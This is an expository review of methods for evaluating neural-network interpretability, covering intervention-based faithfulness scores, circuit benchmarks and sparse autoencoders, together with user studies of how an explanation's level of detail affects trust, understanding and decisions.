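Suppose a network stores *a* + *b* and then adds *c*, but outputs 20 whenever the total is higher than 20. It is wrong for 84 of the 1,000 inputs. The hypothesis of plain addition scores 91.6% for random pairs of inputs, although it is right about what the location holds. A hypothesis that included the limit of 20 would score 100%, because the network's mistakes lower the score only when the hypothesis fails to predict them.

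Most researchers avoid the network's mistakes instead of explaining them. In the BERT study, Geiger and colleagues intervened only on examples that the network classified correctly, and later studies do the same or use networks that make no mistakes. This doesn't completely solve the problem. The network with the limit correctly outputs 12 for (1, 2, 9) and 18 for (9, 9, 0). Inserting the stored sum of the first two numbers from the second run, 18, into the first should give 27, but the network outputs 20 and fails the test.

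As in Friedman and colleagues' comparisons, filtering also means that the score contains no evidence about how the network goes wrong.

### Trading strength for faithfulness

A hypothesis that passes 70% of its tests could be mostly right or badly misleading. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) deal with this by letting an explanation contain different claims for different inputs, and for some inputs no claim about the network's internal computation.

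Researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, a language model with 12 layers, until it could add three numbers from 1 to 10 without error. Then they tested what each layer held. Up to layer 4, they could find each of the three numbers separately. By layer 11, they could find only the total. Between those layers, every hypothesis about a partial sum was partly right. The best hypothesis was that the network had added the first two numbers, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and has no access to the third number while it processes the second.

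One hypothesis passed every test at every layer: that some part of the layer determines the total. It passes even in early layers, where the network hasn't added anything yet, because inserting everything that matters from another run simply produces the other run's answer. Pîslar and colleagues call this the trivial hypothesis and use it to define strength:

> strength = share of inputs that the explanation does *not* assign to the trivial hypothesis

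Their measure of faithfulness is interchange intervention accuracy. The analyst sets a minimum for it, and a program looks for the largest set of inputs on which one of the hypotheses meets that minimum. The program assigns those inputs to that hypothesis and repeats the search on the rest. Any inputs left at the end go to the trivial hypothesis. Strength is therefore a kind of coverage, but it takes no account of how informative each hypothesis is. An input assigned to "the first number is still separate" adds as much strength as one assigned to "the network has added the first two numbers".

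At layer 7 of the adding network, combined explanations were stronger than single hypotheses when the minimum was 90% or more, but the difference disappeared at 80%. Pîslar and colleagues found the same pattern in a logic task with 64 possible inputs, where GPT-2 evaluated whether expressions such as "not (X and not Y)" are true. With a minimum of 100%, single hypotheses covered no more than half of the inputs, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%. With a minimum of 80%, every hypothesis covered all the inputs.

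Some of these figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because tests with a yes/no answer are easy to pass. One hypothesis is that a location holds X′, the value of X after any "not" in front of it. Swapping X′ between two random inputs should change the final answer only a quarter of the time. A location with no effect on the answer would therefore pass about 75% of the tests, not far below the 80% minimum.

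Such an idle location could also do well when the minimum is 100%. Swapping X′ among the 32 inputs on which it is true should never change the answer, so the location passes every test. X is true for 16 of the other 32 inputs, and on those the location would likewise pass every test of the hypothesis that it holds X. Together, the two hypotheses would cover 48 of the 64 inputs, or 75%, which is the figure Pîslar and colleagues report for this combination.

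The network may well store X and X′ where they say it does, but the 75% doesn't show this. The 88% is better evidence, because idle locations could reach only 75% for that combination too. Geiger and colleagues had taken a partial precaution in the BERT study. They looked for the largest set of examples on which a hypothesis passed every test, and required that set to include at least one test where the swap should change the answer.

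### Finding the inputs on which a hypothesis holds

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, use failed tests to work out what is wrong with a hypothesis. They first discard the inputs that the network gets wrong. Then they link two inputs if the network passes the test in both directions, with values from each input inserted into the other. Finally, they search for a large group in which at least 98% of the pairs are linked. The threshold is below 100% because a few stray failures could otherwise break up a consistent group.

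In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-2 Small to judge whether "(*p* and *q*) or *r*" is true, where *p*, *q* and *r* are simple comparisons. They first hypothesized that a certain location in the network holds the final answer, and 78% of the tests passed. The method divided the inputs into a group where "*p* and *q*" was false, so the answer depended only on *r*, and a group where "*p* and *q*" was true, so the answer was always "true". Tests within each group nearly always passed, while tests between the groups often failed.

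This would happen if the location held only *r*. It would then pass every test within a group and half of those between groups, or about 81% overall, which is close to the measured 78%. Li and colleagues therefore replaced the original hypothesis with one that treated "*p* and *q*" and *r* as separate steps. When they repeated the procedure, it separated *p* from *q* as well. They conclude that the network computes "(*p* and *q*) or *r*" and not "(*p* or *r*) and (*q* or *r*)". The two formulas always give the same answer, so comparing outputs could not have distinguished them.

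They also studied how Gemma 2, a language model from Google, answers questions about lists of ten short statements, such as "John fills a cup with beer". They hypothesized that the model finds the answer by storing the position of the relevant statement. Only 24% of pairs passed in both directions, but the hypothesis held well when the statement was in one of the first three positions or the last. On new questions, selecting those with the statement in one of these four positions gave an interchange intervention accuracy of 90%. Selecting questions with a classifier that used the model's internal features raised this to 98%. The new questions were of the same kind as the old ones, so the hypothesis could still fail on unfamiliar inputs, as the simplified bracket networks did.

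A third experiment was meant to isolate the part of Meta's Llama 3.1 that represents a city's language. The overall score was only 14.3%. Within the groups the method found of mostly English-speaking or mostly Spanish-speaking cities, about 98% of the tests passed. But exchanging "English" for "English" should change nothing, so a part of the model that didn't represent language would pass those tests too. Li and colleagues conclude that the supposed language component doesn't represent language in general.

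### How far to trust a score

Researchers usually run only a sample of the possible tests, so the score is an estimate. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, shows how to attach a guaranteed margin to it. If the analyst decides in advance to run *n* independent tests, the true score lies within this margin of the measured one, except with probability *δ*:

> margin = √(ln(2/*δ*) / 2*n*)

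With 1,000 tests and a *δ* of 5%, the margin is 4.3 percentage points, so a measured score of 90% means a true score between about 86% and 94%. This margin holds only if the tests are independent. The million swaps among 1,000 examples in the BERT study wouldn't count as a million tests, because each example appears in about 2,000 of them.

The formula also fails if the analyst keeps checking the score and stops when it looks good. Asiaee gives wider margins that hold no matter when the analyst stops. A more complicated version accounts for how much the results vary and usually needs far fewer tests. Analysts can also concentrate on swaps they expect to fail, as long as they give those results less weight to compensate. If they try many hypotheses and report the best, they need a stricter *δ* for each one.

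Asiaee tested these methods on a network that recognises handwritten digits. One simplified version kept 256 of the 512 units in a layer. When each of those units had a 10% chance of being swapped, the simplified network matched the original 99.0% of the time, and 64 tests were enough to certify a score of at least 90%, compared with 1,141 using the simpler margin. But when the chance of a swap was raised to 50%, the score fell to 68.9%. A published score therefore means little without a description of how the swaps were chosen.

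The score also depends on how the analyst measures disagreement. For another comparison with a 50% chance of swapping, the score was 67.4% when Asiaee counted changed answers and 57.8% when he compared the predicted probabilities. With milder swaps, the difference was too small to detect. Asiaee is clear that a narrow margin of error doesn't make a hypothesis right. It shows that the analyst has estimated the score well, but the score may not measure what the analyst cares about. For example, a thousand tests that an idle location could pass would give a very precise score without showing that the model uses the location.

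### Circuits: doing the task well or staying close to the model

Researchers can also isolate a *circuit*, the parts and connections that matter for a task, without saying what each part computes. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compares methods for finding circuits in four language models. One task is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the right answer is "Mary".

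To test a circuit, they leave its connections alone and replace the values that pass through all the others with values from a different input, such as a sentence with other names. They then measure how strongly the network prefers the right answer to the answer for the other input. They compare this score with the full model's and with that of an "empty circuit", in which they replace everything:

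> recovery = (circuit's score − empty circuit's score) / (full model's score − empty circuit's score)

Suppose the full model scores 4 and the empty circuit scores 0. A circuit that scores 5 has a recovery of 1.25, so it does the task better than the model it is meant to explain. It probably leaves out parts of the model that favour the wrong answer.

| Circuit's score | Recovery | Distance from the full model |
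|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 0.25 |

Mueller and colleagues found that researchers had used "faithfulness" for both of the last two columns, so they split it into two measures. The *integrated circuit performance ratio* rewards high recovery and ranks the circuit that scores 5 first. The *integrated circuit–model distance* rewards recovery close to 1 and treats the circuits that score 3 and 5 as equally poor. Zhou described the same dilemma for rules. Asiaee's score for circuits doesn't distinguish recovery above 1 from recovery of exactly 1, so it would rate the circuit that scores 5 as perfect.

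Recovery also depends on the empty circuit's score. If that score were 2 instead of 0, the circuit that scores 5 would have a recovery of 1.5, with no change to that circuit or the model.

Both measures combine results for ten sizes of circuit, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. The performance ratio is the area under the curve of recovery against circuit size, and the distance is the area between that curve and a recovery of 1. A method whose circuits recovered nothing until they included the whole model would have a distance of about 0.75, and random circuits score between 0.68 and 0.75.

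Small circuits, the ones a person might be able to study, account for little of this area. A method whose circuits recovered nothing with 5% of the connections and everything with 10% or more would have a distance of only about 0.07. A distance of 0.01 is much more impressive, because it normally requires nearly full recovery with 1% or 2% of the connections.

The table gives distances for some of the methods, and lower distances are better. "Exact testing" replaces one connection at a time and measures the effect, while "estimated effects" (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) approximates those effects much faster. "Information flow" looks for connected parts with similar values, without intervening.

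| Task and model | Random circuits | Exact testing | Estimated effects | Information flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing with a name, GPT-2 Small | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.42 |
| Completing with a name, Qwen 2.5 | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.69 |
| Completing with a name, Llama 3.1 | 0.74 | too slow | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| Harder school science questions, Llama 3.1 | 0.74 | too slow | 0.22 | 0.76 |

Estimated effects did best on average by both measures. Surprisingly, exact testing did much worse on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggest this may be partly because exact testing is so slow that they had to use fewer examples. A deeper problem is that the effect of removing each connection alone may not predict the effect of removing many together. Feature attributions had the same difficulty with the credit factors that raised an applicant's risk only in combination.

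A circuit can match the model's behaviour without containing the right connections. To check for this, Mueller and colleagues trained a network to use a circuit they had specified, then scored how well each method ranked the true connections above the others. Random guessing scores about 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The method with the best average distances scored 0.71, a closely related one 0.81, and exact testing 0.28.

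The benchmark also tests hypotheses about what particular locations hold, using only inputs that the model gets right. For multiple-choice questions, the tests found good evidence that models first work out the position of the right answer and then look up its letter. For two-digit addition, the hypothesis was that the model stores whether to carry a one. Gemma 2's results were no better than chance, and the best average for Llama 3.1 was 54%. Both models may add in some other way, or they may represent the carried digit in a form that these methods can't detect.

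### Rebuilding activations from a few features

A circuit doesn't explain what its parts represent, and the *activation* at a single location, which is the list of numbers that the network computes there, can carry many kinds of information at once. A *sparse autoencoder* tries to separate them. It is a small network that turns an activation into a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero for any one input, and then rebuilds the activation from those features. In the form that Li and colleagues describe, the calculation is:

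> features = ReLU(*W*₁ × activation + *b*₁)
>
> reconstruction = *W*₂ × features + *b*₂

Training chooses the numbers in *W*₁, *W*₂, *b*₁ and *b*₂ to make this total as small as possible:

> squared error of the reconstruction + *λ* × sum of the features

A higher *λ* leaves fewer features active, which shortens the description of each activation but worsens the reconstruction. To see how much this matters, researchers replace the original activation in the network with the reconstruction and measure how much performance drops.

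A toy case shows how the two are connected. Suppose an activation consists of the numbers 3 and 0.2, and the rest of the network outputs twice the first number plus ten times the second, which is 8. The autoencoder has one feature for each number. For this activation, the best value of each feature is its number minus half of *λ*, or zero if that is negative.

| *λ* | Reconstruction | Active features | Squared error | Network's output |
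|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 and 0.2 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| 0.2 | 2.9 and 0.1 | 2 | 0.02 | 6.8 |
| 1 | 2.5 and 0 | 1 | 0.29 | 5 |

In the last row, the output falls by 3. Omitting the second number lowers it by 2 but adds only 0.04 to the squared error, because that number is small. Understating the first number lowers it by 1 and adds 0.25. Squared error measures how large the missing part is, not how much the network uses it. The reconstruction combines Godfrey-Smith's two kinds of simplification, because it omits one quantity and misstates another.

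Percentages can make the loss of performance look small. Suppose a language model's average prediction error is normally 3.0, but rises to 3.2 with the reconstruction and to 8.0 if researchers delete the activation. By the same kind of formula as for circuits, the reconstruction recovers (8.0 − 3.2) / (8.0 − 3.0), or 96%, of the performance. This figure is high partly because deleting the activation does so much damage. It is also an average, so the whole loss could fall on one kind of text.

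The difference between the original activation and the reconstruction is the unexplained remainder, which is 0.5 and 0.2 in the last row of the table. If the analyst adds it back, the network outputs 8 again, but part of the calculation now runs through numbers that no feature describes. If the analyst leaves it out, the features fully describe that activation, but in a different network, which outputs 5 instead of 8. The remainder might be noise or might contain something the network relies on, and the analyst can't tell which from its size alone.

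A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the features are meaningful, either. Mueller and colleagues tested whether features from published autoencoders correspond to the steps of a hypothesised algorithm. For each step, they used a training procedure to select the features that best fitted the hypothesis, then measured interchange intervention accuracy. They did the same with the individual numbers in the activation. They also tried swapping the whole activation and using *distributed alignment search*, which learns combinations of the activation's numbers to fit the hypothesis. The table gives the averages across layers for Llama 3.1.

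| What the location should hold | Learned combinations | Individual numbers | Autoencoder features | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right answer (science questions) | 74% | 69% | 55% | 47% |
| Position of the right answer (colour questions) | 77% | 66% | 58% | 46% |
| Whether to carry a one | 54% | 47% | 38% | 35% |
| A city's continent | 75% | 68% | 64% | 53% |
| A city's language | 63% | 58% | 55% | 47% |

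Learned combinations were bound to have an advantage, since the method trains them on the hypothesis. The comparison with individual numbers is more informative. These involve no autoencoder, and they did better than the features in every row. The features might still help researchers discover steps that nobody has thought of, which the benchmark doesn't test. But Mueller and colleagues found that autoencoders gave no improvement for steps that researchers had already specified.

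Li and colleagues had more success using features as inputs to a classifier. In the experiment with ten statements, autoencoder features were better than the statement's position at predicting where the hypothesis held. In the experiment on cities, a classifier based on such features put 90% of new cities in the right group. But the researchers found only a weak connection between the descriptions of the most influential features and the languages concerned, even though the pattern was obvious from looking at the cities in each group.

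## How the level of detail affects the people who use explanations

Researchers test how an explanation's level of detail affects people by showing them different explanations of the same model. They measure three outcomes that are easy to confuse. Trust is how far people rely on the model, or say they do. Understanding is how well they can describe the model or predict its outputs. Decision quality is how well they follow the model when it is right and depart from it when it is wrong. A loan officer who reads the analyst's income rule might trust the model more, predict 95% of its decisions, and still repeat all of its mistakes.

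### What people understand

In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) distinguished two properties that people usually conflate when they call an explanation "simple". An explanation is *sound* if everything in it is true of the system, and *complete* if it describes all of the system. A simplified explanation can be less sound because it distorts how the system works, or less complete because it leaves parts out.

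The study's 17 participants, none with a background in computer science, listened to up to eight songs that a recommender had picked for them. They read explanations on paper and told a researcher why they thought the system had chosen each song. The system took artists from the listening records of people with similar tastes, and 100 decision trees then voted on which of those artists' songs to recommend. The less sound explanations replaced the 100 trees with a surrogate, either a single tree or a tree with only one question. The one-question tree made it look as if one feature, such as loudness, decided everything.

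| Group | Account of how the system chose songs | Similar listeners shown | Overview of the whole process |
|---|---|---|---|
| High soundness, high completeness | sample of the real trees | 15 | yes |
| Medium soundness, medium completeness | one surrogate tree | 10 | no |
| High soundness, low completeness | sample of the real trees | 5 | no |
| Low soundness, high completeness | one-question surrogate | 15 | yes |

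Kulesza and colleagues scored understanding from 0 to 10, based on correct statements minus incorrect ones. The first group had three of the four highest scores, with a maximum of 8.4, and the fourth group had the second-highest average. The third group's scores were among the lowest. The researchers conclude that completeness matters more than soundness.

These results are only suggestive, because each group had four or five people and there were no significance tests. Part of the case against soundness comes from how the researchers grouped the results. They report that fewer people understood the choice of artists as soundness rose, but everyone in the low-soundness group had the overview, which explained that choice, and half of the high-soundness participants lacked it. The first and fourth groups differ only in soundness, and between those two, the sounder explanation led to better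 understanding.

A much larger study, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), found that a sound and complete explanation can be the worst one. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments, most of them with help from a linear model. Everyone with a model saw the same apartments and, with one exception, the same predictions. The model used two or eight features, and its coefficients were either visible or hidden.

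In the first experiment, 1,250 people guessed what the model would predict before they saw its answer. Those who could see the two-feature model made the smallest errors, with a gap of about 0.9 standard deviations from the other groups, based on the published test statistic. The largest errors came from people who could see the eight-feature model, although they had everything they needed to calculate the answer. The second experiment, with 750 new participants and lower prices, gave the same pattern.

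The difference in tasks probably explains most of the disagreement with Kulesza and colleagues. Describing a system during a session of up to two hours is easier with a full account of it. People predicting a price from eight coefficients had to do a longer sum in their heads than people with two.

### What people trust

In the music study, the group with the one-question surrogate gave the three lowest trust scores. They correctly rated their explanations as unsound but wrongly rated them as incomplete. Across all participants, soundness and completeness ratings differed by an average of only 1.5 points on a 21-point scale, so people apparently could not tell a distortion from an omission.

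*How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert, 2019) varied both the model and the explanation. Its 286 valid participants each labelled 15 tweets as offensive or not, then did so again while seeing a classifier's answers. The classifier was right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. Some participants also saw four words highlighted in each tweet, either those that most influenced the classifier or words picked at random. Given only the four influential words, the classifiers repeated their original answers at least 97% of the time, compared with 72% to 77% for random words.

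The last column of the table is the share of opportunities in which people dropped a correct label for the classifier's wrong one.

| Classifier's accuracy | Highlighted words | Reported trust | Reported understanding | Mistakes followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | influential | 2.7 | 3.9 | 36% |
| 97% | random | 2.7 | 3.7 | 17% |
| 97% | none | 3.0 | 4.1 | 6% |
| 76% | influential | 2.6 | 3.8 | 12% |
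| 76% | random | 2.2 | 2.9 | 13% |
| 76% | none | 2.6 | 3.7 | 11% |
| 3% | influential | 1.9 | 2.5 | 7% |
| 3% | random | 2.0 | 2.5 | 7% |
| 3% | none | 2.0 | 2.9 | 9% |

Participants' reported trust depended mainly on the classifier's accuracy, and no explanation raised it. Explanations that showed random words lowered trust in the 76% accurate classifier, while those that showed influential words did not. Papenmeier and colleagues conclude that accuracy matters more than fidelity, but they varied accuracy from 3% to 97% and fidelity only from about three-quarters to nearly 100%, which biased the comparison towards finding a larger effect of accuracy. Participants had also just labelled the same tweets themselves, so they could easily spot a bad classifier, whereas a loan applicant can't check a model's decision this way.

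People also seem to have judged how well they understood a classifier by whether its answers matched the data. The classifier with 3% accuracy nearly always gave the opposite answer to the one with 97% accuracy, so it was just as predictable, yet participants rated its predictability about a point lower.

### Whether people catch the model's mistakes

People who saw the 97% classifier's influential words highlighted reported slightly less trust in it than people who saw no highlighting, but they followed its mistakes six times as often (36% against 6%). The more faithful explanation therefore led to worse decisions when the classifier was wrong. However, the classifier made only about one mistake in each set of 15 tweets, and each condition had around 32 people, so those percentages represent perhaps 11 people and two people. Papenmeier and colleagues describe this measure as ambiguous and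 highly variable.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found a similar effect in far larger groups. Their model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the coefficients moved away from that price less than people who could not, by about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.3 in the second (converted from the test statistics). With ordinary apartments, participants followed the visible two-feature model no more closely than the hidden eight-feature one, although on average they would have done better to copy the model.

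Two later experiments looked for the cause:

- In the third, 999 people estimated every price before they knew that they would see a model. Visible coefficients then made no detectable difference to whether they corrected its mistakes.
- In the fourth, 800 people used a two-feature model, and half of them saw a red warning that two of the apartments had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, visible coefficients again held people closer to the bad price, by 0.35 to 0.4 standard deviations. With the warning, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could no longer detect this effect.

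The researchers suggest that the coefficients distracted people from the apartment itself. The effect still appeared in the fourth experiment, which never asked people to predict the model's price. This counts against the alternative explanation that people became anchored to a price they could work out in advance. The researchers themselves found the same coefficients very useful for working out which apartments the model would overprice. People pricing one apartment after another may not have the time that an auditor has to look for such faults.

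### Explanations from language models

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked 125 people to judge a language model's answers to hard science and maths questions. Each person saw four right answers and four wrong ones and earned a bonus for each correct judgment. Some saw only the answer. Others also saw the model's reasoning trace (the text it generates before answering), a summary of that trace, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. A second model wrote these arguments afterwards. The last column of the table shows how often people agreed that the text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer.

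| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | – |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces make people accept answers whether or not they are right. Their figures don't support this, because people who saw traces accepted many more right answers but no more wrong ones. Only the one-sided argument raised acceptance of both. Palod and colleagues favour showing arguments on both sides, which had the lowest acceptance of wrong answers. But each percentage comes from about 100 judgments and they report no significance tests, so a difference of seven points could easily be chance.

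The choice between formats also depends on how often the model is right. People with traces and people with two-sided arguments both judged 60.4% of answers correctly, but they tied only because half of the answers were wrong. If the model were right 90% of the time and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as they did here, those with traces would judge about 72% of answers correctly and those with two-sided arguments about 66%. People who accepted every answer would be correct 90% of the time.

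People most often credited the one-sided argument with showing how the AI reached its answer, although a different model had written it after seeing that answer. When people rated a trace as helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly, compared with 36% and 67% when they rated it as unhelpful. People may find a fluent trace helpful because it persuades them, which would explain why they made worse decisions when they felt they understood.

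Palod and colleagues report that a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues found that explanations from language models increased people's reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources reduced reliance on wrong ones. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), participants rated the accuracy of a chatbot's statements about data at 2.55 with citations, 2.44 with code and 0.93 with neither. They also reported understanding the system better with citations than with code, although code is the more exact record of a calculation. These ratings don't show that participants could identify false statements.

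Much recent work measures satisfaction, which is even further from understanding. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) found that people were more satisfied with explanations they rated as feasible, trustworthy and complete, while complexity was relatively weakly related to satisfaction. This is consistent with Kulesza and colleagues' view that detail need not put people off. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) uses a stricter test. People study an explanation briefly, then try the task without it, and researchers compare them with people who studied only examples. The paper concludes that explanations from language models are not yet good enough to teach people an active learning strategy.

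### The least precise description that is enough

Broniatowski (2021), in *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a general account of how much detail people use, based on *fuzzy-trace theory*. The theory holds that people store the same information at several levels of precision at once. The most precise is the *verbatim* version, such as "a 7% chance of rain". The others are *gists*, which keep only a meaningful distinction, such as "essentially no chance of rain". People prefer to decide using the least precise version that still separates their options.

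The right level of detail in an explanation depends on the decision it has to support. Suppose a lender's model estimates the risk of default at 12% for one applicant and 24% for another, and the lender approves anyone below 30%. The lender can approve both knowing only that each risk is low. If it has money for only one loan, it needs to know which risk is lower. If it bases each interest rate on the risk, it needs the percentages. Broniatowski recommends giving users no more detail than their decision requires and reserving detailed accounts of the mechanism for technical staff.

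People also differ in how they handle detail. *The Role of Individual User Differences in Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning* (Gleaves, Schwartz and Broniatowski, 2020) found that users who scored higher on numeracy and on overriding their first intuition reported making more sense of a system's output. Their survey answers also suggested that making sense of an output is distinct from being able to explain how the system produced it. But the researchers did not vary the level of detail, and they drew these distinctions from 39 survey measures answered by only 43 people, too few for a stable result.

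The experiments support parts of the theory. Broniatowski cites Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' finding that visible models can impair people's ability to correct mistakes. Their red warning is an even better example, because the coarse statement "this apartment is unusual" improved people's estimates where exact coefficients had made them worse. In the music study, the overview left out the details of every tree, but half of the people who referred to it described the process correctly, a higher share than for any other explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues' students made no mistakes when they relied on a single anchor.

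A gist can still be based on the wrong distinction. Broniatowski notes that an expert who sees a yes/no classifier with 26.7% accuracy will realise that reversing its answers gives 73.3%, while a novice may dismiss it as the worst on the list. In a more extreme case, Papenmeier and colleagues' participants rated the 3% classifier unpredictable. The gist "it's bad" was enough for deciding not to trust the classifier, but it left out that the opposite of its answer was nearly always right. The warning about unusual apartments worked because researchers who already knew the model's weakness had written it. The theory predicts that people will settle on a gist, but someone still has to know which gist they need.

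The most detailed explanations produced the best results in the music study, but this isn't clear evidence against the theory, because participants had to describe the system instead of choosing between options, which requires more detail. The simplest account of the songs was also false, so its failure doesn't count against explanations that are coarse but true. None of these experiments varied precision alone. A direct test would give loan officers the same decision and the same model, vary the width of the true ranges they see for each applicant's risk, and measure how wide the ranges could get before the decisions became worse.
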